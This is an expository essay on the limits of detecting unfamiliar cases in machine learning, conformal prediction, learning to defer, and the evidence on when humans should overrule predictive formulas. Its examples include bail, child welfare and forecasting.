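- Larger models trained on more data do detect unfamiliar images better, but progress is slow. Even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the features of ImageNet photos and of similar unfamiliar images overlapped enough to leave an error of over 5% that no distance method could remove.

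All three kinds of detector would probably miss the widow, because her claim looks like an ordinary trader's by each of these measures.

### When detection can be learned

These are failures of particular detectors, and somebody might invent a better one. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a detector of any kind could succeed. It counts detection as learnable if some training method, given enough familiar cases and no unfamiliar ones, can get arbitrarily close to the best rule that its type of model allows. The same method must do this for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases in a stated range.

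If the range covers every possible mixture, detection isn't learnable for any model type worth considering. The obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that could come from either group. Suppose the forty-payment pattern can come from a trader or a funeral. The best rule flags the pattern if funerals will make up 60% of the claims that show it, but not if they will make up 1%. The old claims contain no funerals, so the council can't learn the percentage from them, however many it has. Fang and colleagues prove that any such overlap makes detection unlearnable for standard neural networks that only have to answer "familiar" or "unfamiliar". They suspect that some overlap may be tolerable when the model also has to sort the familiar cases into several classes.

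Even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, standard neural networks can learn to detect unfamiliar ones in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A form with twenty yes/no boxes has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and with enough claims the software could record every combination that ordinary claimants produce and flag the rest. When the possible inputs are unlimited, there are always gaps between the recorded cases, and the data don't show which gaps belong to ordinary cases that haven't turned up yet. The number of possible digital images is technically finite, but a black-and-white picture of ten by ten dots already has about 10³⁰ versions, so the theorem is little help with any realistic amount of data.

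In practice, developers have a fixed number of data sets. If inputs also stay within fixed limits, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on both the familiar cases and every kind of unfamiliar case that might appear alongside them. Given a suitable type of model, a minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs meets these conditions. For example, a system for reading handwritten digits can learn to reject photographs. Where the two kinds of input look alike, Fang and colleagues say that detection may not be learnable, and they leave the theory of such cases open.

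Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), finds similar limits when the detector only has to rank cases by how unusual they are, and it repeats the advice not to expect one detector that works everywhere. These results may be too pessimistic, because they require a rate of learning that holds across the whole range of situations at once. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes this kind of requirement and finds that several of the negative results become positive. It also observes that detection works reasonably well in practice. But the amount of data needed can then vary with the situation, so the relaxed requirement is little help to a council that wants to know whether its own 300,000 claims are enough.

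### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty by replacing its single answer with a set of answers, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a yes/no decision, the set may contain both answers, which is a natural reason to refer the case to a person.

Suppose the hospital from the heat example wants a range that contains the actual number of admissions 90% of the time. It takes 99 past days that it didn't use for training and notes how far the forecast missed on each. On the 90 mild days the forecast missed by at most six patients, and on the nine hot days by between 10 and 25. The hospital sorts the 99 misses and takes the 90th smallest, which is six. It then gives each new forecast as a range of plus or minus six patients.

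The guarantee comes from counting. If the new day is like the old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, although its ranges will be wide. The 100 days must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally likely. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) shows that the proof uses this assumption to establish the probability of each place in the ranking.

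If half the days next summer are hot, the new days are no longer exchangeable with the old. The range of plus or minus six will still cover the mild days but miss the hot ones, so the hit rate will fall from 90% to about 50%. The hospital gets no warning from the ranges, because they are just as narrow on hot days.

Tibshirani and colleagues also show how to adjust the range for a shift in the inputs, using the weights from the textbook correction described earlier, P_new(x) / P_old(x). Hot days were one in eleven and will be one in two, so each old hot day counts as 5.5 days and each old mild day as 0.55. The new day is included with its own weight, and its unknown miss is treated as infinitely large. For a new hot day, the weights add up to 104.5. The hospital adds them in order from the smallest miss to the largest and takes the miss at which the running total reaches 90% of 104.5. The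 mild days contribute only 49.5, so the total doesn't reach that level until the hot day with the largest miss, which makes the range plus or minus 25.

With only two hot days among the 99, the new hot day would carry 20% of the total weight. The old days would then total only 80%, short of the required 90%, so the range would include every possible number of patients. That range is useless as a forecast, but it correctly reflects how few hot days there were, and a hospital could treat it as a signal to ask a doctor. The hospital gets this signal only if it knows how the new days differ from the old and the weights describe that difference correctly.

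*JAWS* (2022) confirms that the weighted method keeps its guarantee when only the inputs shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) spells out the assumptions. The link between inputs and outcome must stay the same, so the weights don't help if the town has opened cooling centres and a 33-degree day now produces fewer patients. In the standard version, the new population also can't depend on the training data. The lender whose applicants all bought Oxford shoes breaks that assumption, because its model caused the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends the weights to cases where the link also changes, but it uses a sample from the new population, and the council has only the widow's case.

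Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases. A system can therefore have a good hit rate, or a good test score, and still fail on every funeral collection.

### Learning when to hand over

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, however good the person who receives it is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed taking that person's strengths and weaknesses into account, and called this learning to defer. In its example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at these cases, the model should decide them despite its uncertainty, although an ordinary referral rule would send them to the doctor. If the doctor is unusually good at diagnosing some other disease, the model should refer those cases more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

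Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train such a system. The builder collects past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer, and adds "defer" to the list of classes. Training rewards the model for a high score on the right answer and, whenever the expert was right, for a high score on "defer" as well. They prove that the ideal result of this training is the best possible rule, which defers when

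chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the model is right

The expert may have information that the model lacks, which could save the widow from a wrong decision. Suppose that clerks, who open the bank statements, were right on 99% of the old forty-payment claims and the model on 94%. The trained system would send every such claim to a clerk, including the widow's, even with no sign that hers is unusual. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a penalty on each referral. Clerks prevent five errors per hundred of these claims, so with a referral penalty of 1, referring them is worthwhile once the penalty for an error exceeds 20, which is a low threshold for grave decisions.

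This way of choosing between the model and the expert works for the widow's claim because it resembles claims in the training data. Those cases all come from one fixed distribution. If a kind of case is missing from it, there is no record of how well either the model or the expert handles such cases, so the model also has no relevant data for predicting which of them should decide.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested what happens to deferral when the data shift. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Two methods learned during training when to defer, and five others estimated uncertainty and deferred above a threshold. Good deferral should raise accuracy on the images the model keeps. Even on ordinary test images, the accuracy of both learned methods began to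 fall as they deferred more, one after about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned a shortcut and mainly deferred diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise, that method's accuracy on the images it kept fell at every rate of deferral, because it was deferring images it was more likely to classify correctly than the ones it kept.

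Some of the uncertainty methods handled noise better. The best was SWAG, which runs an image through ten slightly different versions of the model and measures how much they disagree. But a similar method, MC dropout, did badly even on ordinary images. The study covers one data set, and its two learned methods applied a fixed penalty for referrals without using any doctor's track record, so it provides little evidence about systems that have learned a particular doctor's strengths. The most revealing test was one that Wundram and Baumgartner abandoned. No model acceptably classified images from a camera that was not used for the training data, so they judged it pointless to examine deferral. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models would at least have referred those images, which a clinic with the new camera would want to know.

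Experts' reliability also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Standard learning to defer treats such a person as equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues built a version that accounts for the time and the expert's recent results. On an image-sorting task with simulated experts whose drift was modelled on that of three real annotators, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though for one of the three the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

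Mou and colleagues assume that only the expert changes and that the task stays the same, so their system doesn't show what happens when an unforeseen kind of case arrives. When the expert seems less reliable, the model takes over more cases. The system gets information about her performance only from the cases it refers to her, so it can't detect that she has recovered if it refers very few. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional referrals just to check, and say that experts should remain able to override the system.

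### Is an imperfect detector worth having?

How much an imperfect detector helps depends on how many unfamiliar cases it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how common unfamiliar cases are. Li and colleagues report figures for 14 image models, with the threshold set so that 5% of familiar images raised false alarms. At that setting, the confidence-type scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

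Suppose the council had a detector that caught 40% of unforeseen claims, slightly better than that average, with the same 5% of false alarms. For 10,000 claims the result would be:

| Unforeseen claims in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Files to read per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 500 | 126 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 495 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 450 | 2 |

In an upheaval like the pandemic, when strange cases are common, the detector is clearly worth having. In a normal year, the clerks read 126 files for each strange claim they find. That takes 21 hours at ten minutes a file, but it is eight times better than picking files at random. When a decision could make someone lose her home, 21 hours may be justified, provided the clerks can keep up and judge the claim correctly. The false alarms have some use too, because confidence scores tend to flag ambiguous cases, where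 the model also makes some of its ordinary mistakes.

Actual detectors could do better or worse than this. They do better when strange cases look very different from familiar ones, as the theory suggests. They can also do much worse. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same setting, it missed more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92% from another. A detector that flagged 5% of examples at random would miss 95%. (The first collection poses the same kind of question as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly.)

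Systems can't reliably flag unforeseen cases, though a detector can still be useful. If the council relies on one, nobody reviews the cases it misses. In a normal year, six of the ten strange claims would go through without review, almost certainly including the widow's. Because stopping a benefit is so serious, the council could do without a detector and send every recommendation to stop one to a clerk, but the clerk could then also overrule the software in the many cases where it is right.

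## When should a person overrule a formula?

Whether a clerk's review of the software's recommendations does more good than harm depends on when she overrules them. Psychologists were arguing about when to overrule a formula long before machine learning. They used "formula" to mean any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a prediction, from a points table to an equation, so the term covers modern predictive systems.

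### The professor's broken leg

Meehl sets out his broken-leg case in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). A formula gives a professor a 0.90 chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he is in a hip cast. The formula is sound, but broken legs are so rare that its builder had no reason to include them.

Meehl names four features that make this override safe:

- The broken leg is an objective fact, and anyone can establish it with near certainty.
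- Its link to the outcome is almost perfect, and the evidence for that link is the experience of everyone who has ever known someone in a cast.
- It cancels the other factors. However much the professor loves films, he still can't get to the cinema.
- The prediction needs no disputed theory, only common sense.

Most reasons for overruling a formula are too weak to justify doing so. Suppose a formula rates a man as a bad risk, but a parole board member wants to release him because he seems to have made peace with his father. She has inferred the reconciliation from one interview, and nobody knows how strongly such reconciliations affect reoffending. The man's drinking and lack of a job still count against him, and her reasoning depends on a theory about fathers and crime that some psychologists would dispute.

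The widow's case is much closer to the broken leg. The undertaker's name is on the bank statement, and everybody knows what a funeral collection is. The case is slightly weaker on the third feature, because the funeral explains these forty payments but wouldn't explain forty more in each of the next three months.

Meehl's advice is to overrule the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

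### The record of people against formulas

He was so strict because the evidence favored formulas. By 1957 he had found 27 studies that compared the predictions of clinicians (his word for any expert who judges informally) with those of a formula. The formula was clearly more accurate in 17 and about as accurate as the clinicians in the other 10.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, made by people ranging from novices to medical specialists. Grove and Meehl (1996) first described the results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians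 were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. (The full report in 2000 gives 63, 8 and 65.) Grove and Meehl could find nothing in common among the eight exceptions, which they had hoped would reveal a field where clinicians excel. Experience and training made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

Many of the winning formulas were crude. In the 1940s a psychologist called Wittman predicted how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up scores on 30 items, with weights set by judgement. Her scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45%. Some of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. People supplied much of the information, but the formula combined it more accurately than the psychiatrists did.

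Extra information didn't help experts beat the formula either. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of new students. The formula used only two facts, an aptitude score and the student's rank or record at school. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

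More recent evidence supports this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm's advice made people more accurate, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

### What happens when averages decide the winner

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts this record but thinks it should surprise nobody. In Meehl's comparison, the question has a short list of possible answers, the facts are machine-readable, and people and formulas are judged by their average performance. Recht argues that a statistical formula wins almost by definition under those conditions.

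His proof starts by grouping together everyone with the same record. If the record is all that a judge may use, everyone in the group must get the same prediction, p. Let q be the share of the group for whom the outcome actually occurs. Write S(p, 1) for the penalty for predicting p when it occurs and S(p, 0) for the penalty when it doesn't. The group's average penalty is then

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

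and the overall score is the average of these penalties, with larger groups counting for more. The judge can choose only p. The best choice therefore depends on q and on the type of penalty, and on nothing else about the people in the group.

Suppose 94 of a hundred claimants who show the forty-payment pattern have undeclared income. A common penalty for a prediction is the squared gap between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the claimant has undeclared income and 0 if not. Predicting 0.80 for everyone in the group gives an average penalty of 0.076, and predicting 1 gives 0.060. Predicting 0.94, the group's rate, gives the lowest possible average, 0.056. A formula built on past rates is designed to predict that rate, and a clerk who reads the same columns can at best match it. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of penalty determines the best way to predict.

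The proof uses the value of q for the people now being judged, which nobody knows until their outcomes occur. The formula has to use the rate among earlier people instead, which is a good substitute only if the future resembles the past. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years. He says that if outcomes are completely different from past experience, neither the clinician nor the formula can predict them.

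That is true of cases that are new to both. But the proof doesn't apply once a clerk opens the widow's bank statement, because the clerk and the software are no longer using the same record.

This also means the proof can't account for all of the evidence. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Sarbin's counsellors could have beaten the formula if they had used their interviews well, so their failure to do so is a finding about people and wasn't guaranteed by any definition.

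### One person, many averages

Clinicians have long objected that you can learn nothing about an individual from an average. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life.

Grove and Meehl argue that statistics about groups also apply to individual cases. In their example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once but lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner would be foolish to think that the odds don't matter just because he will only play once. The statistician Bradford Hill argued instead that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as the statistics.

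Both replies are convincing, but they leave open which average to use. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. The figure for white men of 75 rises for those with his heart-valve damage, then falls for those who also walk five miles a day and have given up smoking. Each figure is correct for its group. A formula can't have a separate group for every combination of facts, since just ten yes/no facts produce 1,024 combinations.

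A broken-leg override moves someone into a narrower group. The widow is one of the claimants with forty small payments, most of whom have undeclared income. She is also one of the recently bereaved whose neighbours have held a collection, and hardly any of them have undeclared income. The council has no figures for the second group, but the clerk can still be confident about it because the rate is obvious from ordinary life. The parole board member also puts her prisoner in a narrower group, men who have made peace with their fathers, but she is only guessing how many of them reoffend.

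### Good overrides inside a bad record

Grove and Meehl take seriously the worry that rare facts could together affect a sizeable share of people. Each fact may be too unusual for a formula to include, but there are many different ones. They respond first that the clinician and the formula are right equally often where they agree, so clinicians who were usually right when they overruled the formula would be more accurate overall. Clinicians are not more accurate overall, so their overrides must tend to be wrong.

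Grove and Meehl then qualify this themselves. Not every disagreement comes from a special fact. Often the clinician is looking at the same facts as the formula and weighing them badly or inconsistently, and these disagreements can outnumber the good overrides. In an invented example, a clinician and a formula answer 1,000 yes/no questions and disagree on 200:

| Why they disagree | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
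|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows of a fact as clear as a broken leg | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| The clinician weighs the same facts differently | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 110 |

The clinician gets 20 fewer cases right than the formula, even though her broken-leg overrides are excellent. If a manager persuaded her to stop making those overrides but she changed nothing else, she would get 16 more cases wrong. If she kept them and followed the formula in every other case, she would get 126 of the 200 right, 16 more than the formula.

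Average accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model or a person handles true exceptions. A model with a good average can still fail on rare cases that a clerk with a poor average may handle well. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated disagreements over true exceptions from other disagreements between clinicians and formulas. They suggested that clinicians learn how rarely they beat the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it.

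Whether people can keep to such a threshold is less clear. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work showing that people also rely too much on algorithms when their own knowledge is more valuable.

### How many false exceptions are too many?

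How high the threshold should be depends on how often the person sees exceptions that aren't there. Suppose a formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases, and a batch of 1,000 cases also contains nine true exceptions, all of which it gets wrong. A reviewer spots all nine and so prevents nine errors. She also overrules the formula in some ordinary cases that look odd to her. In each of those the chance of an error was 0.1, and after her override it is 0.9, so each false exception adds 0.8 expected errors. She breaks even at

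9 / 0.8 = 11.25

After 11 false exceptions she is still slightly ahead, and the twelfth puts her behind. The batch has 991 ordinary cases, so she does more harm than good if she misjudges more than about one in 88 of them. That is a demanding standard even for someone who never misses a real exception, and it explains why Meehl wanted overrides to be so rare.

Errors are seldom equally harmful, though. If a missed exception does 100 times as much harm as a false override, catching nine exceptions prevents as much harm as 900 false overrides would do, and the limit rises to 900 / 0.8 = 1,125 false exceptions. The batch has fewer ordinary cases than that, so she could overrule the formula every time and still do less harm than someone who always followed it.

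If overruling the formula every time works better than following it, the council should change what the software does by default. The calculation understates the problem because it gives missed exceptions a weight of 100 and every other mistake a weight of 1. Someone whose benefit is wrongly stopped can lose her home, whether the reason is a funeral or an ordinary misreading of her account. If all such mistakes had a weight of 100, overruling a recommendation to stop an ordinary claim would add an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 and prevent one of 0.1 × 100, so the clerk would reduce harm on average even without being able to recognize unusual cases.

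*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, gives the general rule for such defaults. The choice is between offering a kidney to patients in the usual order and departing from that order. If wrongly keeping to the order costs 1 and wrongly departing from it costs β, the kidney should stay in the usual order when the probability that it belongs there is at least

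1 / (1 + β)

The study's reported results use a β of 0.5, which gives a threshold of two thirds. For the council, wrongly stopping a benefit is 100 times as bad as wrongly paying it, so β is 100 and payments should continue whenever the chance that the claimant is innocent is at least 1/101, or about 1%. The software gave the widow a 6% chance of being innocent, so with this threshold she would have kept her benefit even if nobody had noticed the funeral.

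### When the override is the dangerous mistake

In other settings, a mistaken override does more harm than a missed one. Suppose a hospital's formula recommends keeping a patient in intensive care, but a doctor thinks a loose sensor is causing the alarming readings. If she is right and he stays anyway, he spends a needless night there, a harm of 1. If she is wrong and moves him to an ordinary ward, he may die, a harm of 100. Her nine correct overrides now prevent a total harm of only 9. If the formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases, overriding it in one ordinary case that she mistakes for an exception adds, on average, a harm of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1 = 89.9, about ten times what all nine correct overrides prevent.

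The same reasoning gives a threshold for any single case. If F is the cost of overruling the formula when it is right, and M the cost of following it when it is wrong, overruling is better when

chance that the formula is wrong > F / (F + M)

| Cost of following a wrong formula (M) | Cost of overruling a right one (F) | Overrule when the chance that it is wrong is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
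| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

The last row is relevant to whether people should have the final word on grave decisions. A social worker may leave a child in a violent home or take a child from a safe one, and both mistakes are terrible. Making both mistakes 100 times worse leaves the threshold for overruling the formula at 50%. High stakes are a good reason to look harder at a case, but they favour overruling only when following a wrong formula is worse than overruling a right one.

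The chance in this rule has to reflect everything the person knows, and her own feeling of certainty is a poor measure of that chance. Meehl's remedy was to record each time a clinician insists that a case is different, and later check how often such claims were correct. A council could do this with its clerks' overrides, but at nine true exceptions per thousand cases, it would take a long time to collect enough of them to learn much. The record would also mix funerals with every other kind of oddity, so it would give little guidance on the next kind. For a case nobody has seen before, the clerk has to fall back on Meehl's four features.

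A loose sensor can meet even the 99% threshold because the doctor can look at it and check, but a vague sense that the patient seems better cannot. On this account, a person needs a fact that the formula lacks, and that fact has to make the formula's error likely enough given the consequences of a wrong decision. An unusual case or high stakes are not enough on their own. Recht would still limit the formula's authority because the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, but this moral argument doesn't make the clerk's predictions more accurate.

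## Do people who overrule algorithms pick the right cases?

Meehl proposed recording overrides and checking later how many were right. In many jobs, only one kind of override can be checked. If a judge jails a man whom software recommended releasing until his trial, nobody finds out whether he would have missed his court date. If she releases a man whom the software recommended jailing, his behaviour over the next few months shows whether she was right.

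Researchers can't reliably test risk-scoring software by looking only at the defendants whom judges released. A judge may have released them because of something the software's data don't include, such as a steady job. They may then be safer than jailed defendants with the same risk score, and a test that used only them would make the software look better than it is. If judges choose badly, the test would make the software look worse than it is.

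### Comparing strict judges with lenient ones

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, filled the gap by using differences in how strict judges are. They studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges work rotating shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines which judge each one gets, so the judges see similar mixes of defendants. In the study, "misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

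In an invented example, one judge releases 70% of her defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A second releases 80%, with a misconduct rate of 13%, and a third releases 90%, with a rate of 14%. These figures lie on a straight line that reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%. So if the city released everybody, including the people these judges jailed, about 15% would commit misconduct.

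The same method gives the software's record. Suppose the defendants at or below a certain risk score make up 80% of the total, and the line for that group reaches 11%. Software that released exactly those people would then have a misconduct rate of 11%. The second judge also releases 80%, but her rate is 13%, so her choices are two percentage points worse. Angelova and colleagues always compare a judge with software that releases the same share of people, so being lenient doesn't count against her.

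Without this use of chance, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the software. They got that range by assuming first the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant.

### Most bail judges did worse than the software

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Their misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the software's would have been at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and that 69% did worse than if they had picked at random whom to release. (The standard errors are 6 and 14 points, so the second figure is much less certain.)

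The totals show how experienced judges could do worse than chance at choosing whom to jail. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and 132 of those committed misconduct. If the judges had released all 1,000, an estimated 147 would have. The 170 people they jailed would thus have added about 15 cases of misconduct, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among the people they released. The 9% is rough, because changing the estimated rate for all defendants by one percentage point would change it by about six.

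The law in this city tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but perhaps they were pursuing some other goal. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. The researchers also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, in case judges were favouring some kinds of defendant. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the software. The result also doesn't depend much on extending the line to 100%. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the worst and best assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the software.

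### What the better judges did with the same report

The results for individual judges are too noisy to identify the 10% who beat the software. Angelova and colleagues therefore divided the judges into a weaker group, each with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the software, and a stronger group of the rest. The two groups overruled the software about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they treated facts the software didn't use.

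The judges had little information that the software lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. Beyond the software's inputs, the report included details such as the defendant's address, whether he had a telephone, and a detailed description of the charge. In about 10% of cases, an officer had also noted an aggravating factor, usually that the defendant might be a threat to the community.

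The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although both facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. An out-of-state address has the first of Meehl's four features, since anyone can check it, but it lacks the second, a strong link to the outcome.

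The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a weaker judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

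Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group (standard error 12 points). Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the gap between judges is probably not just luck. *Man and machine* cautions that 62 judges is a small sample, and 10% of them is only about six people.

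### A fault in a child-welfare score

The child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has the same problem with missing outcomes. If the worker who takes a call decides against an investigation, nobody finds out what a visit to the family would have shown. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used an accident to check the workers' decisions another way.

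From August 2016, software gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. It flagged the highest-risk calls for "mandatory" investigation, although a worker could decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. Then a fault made some database searches return zeros, so the screen showed wrong scores for some calls. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made in 11,802 calls.

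| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls flagged as mandatory whose correct score was too low for the flag | 57% |
| Calls shown a score of 11 to 15 whose correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| All other calls shown a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The last two rows would be the same if the workers had simply followed the score on the screen. Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they resisted noticeably only in the top band. The visits supported the workers' choices. Among investigated calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

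The workers had heard the caller and could check the county's records, which still had the correct family history where the software had read zeros. They had also learned to assess calls before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped but couldn't test it, because they were analysing past decisions. The researchers also wonder whether workers hired after the software arrived would do as well.

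The workers may have overruled wrong scores without noticing that they were wrong. Someone who has just read that a family has a long history with child services may send the call for investigation whatever the score. This is encouraging for human oversight, because forming your own view of a case is easier than detecting a fault in a calculation, but it only works as long as people keep reading the file.

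The study mostly measures the workers' decisions against the score the software would have given if it had calculated correctly, so it doesn't show that the workers were better than software that functions properly. Their advantage was that they had the right records, and repairing the database would remove much of it. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls, though some of those families may have been only just below the cut-off.

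### A trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital admissions as a more direct measure of whether decisions about child-protection calls were good, since hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Their randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, compared decisions made with and without a risk tool. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions related to maltreatment, and admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Access to the tool also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

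One reason, judging from the workers' discussion notes, may be that they paid more attention to information that complemented the score when they could see it. A score that summarises hundreds of records could leave them more time to consider what the caller said.

The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers with the tool would do better than the tool alone, but they had to estimate how the tool would do alone, since the agency didn't run a fully automatic system. Angelova and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for bail and found that most judges with an algorithm would do worse than the algorithm alone. The two results are compatible, because a child-protection worker may know far more about a family than a bail judge learns about a defendant from a short report.

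People may also follow software for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She thinks recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a release that goes wrong is easier to defend if the software advised it. If so, the overrides researchers observe leave out cases in which a judge disagreed with the software but followed it because that seemed safer.

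### Sales forecasts, where everyone sees the answer

Companies that forecast demand later learn how much of a product sold, so they can check both the software's forecast and the planner's changed version. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, did this with more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Large changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate, while small ones often made them worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

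*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the four companies in more detail: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts. Excluding the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the reduction would have been more than 20 points.

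More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. In Fildes and Goodwin's example, the software forecasts sales of 600, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. They blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They think large changes do better because a planner who makes one may have to justify it to senior managers, and so tends to wait for reliable information that the software lacks. Small changes are often tweaks, and some planners seemed to make them to show that they were still doing their job. This isn't a reason for planners to make their changes bigger, because a large change is only a sign that the planner knows something.

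At the retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the planners were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, so they might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 while still expecting to sell 500. Their changes may have been sensible for ordering stock, though nobody had checked. Researchers who score an override have to know what the person was trying to achieve, which is why it matters that the bail judges had a single legal goal.

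More recent evidence is not encouraging, even though planners find out every time whether they were right. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Downward changes again did better, particularly large ones. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

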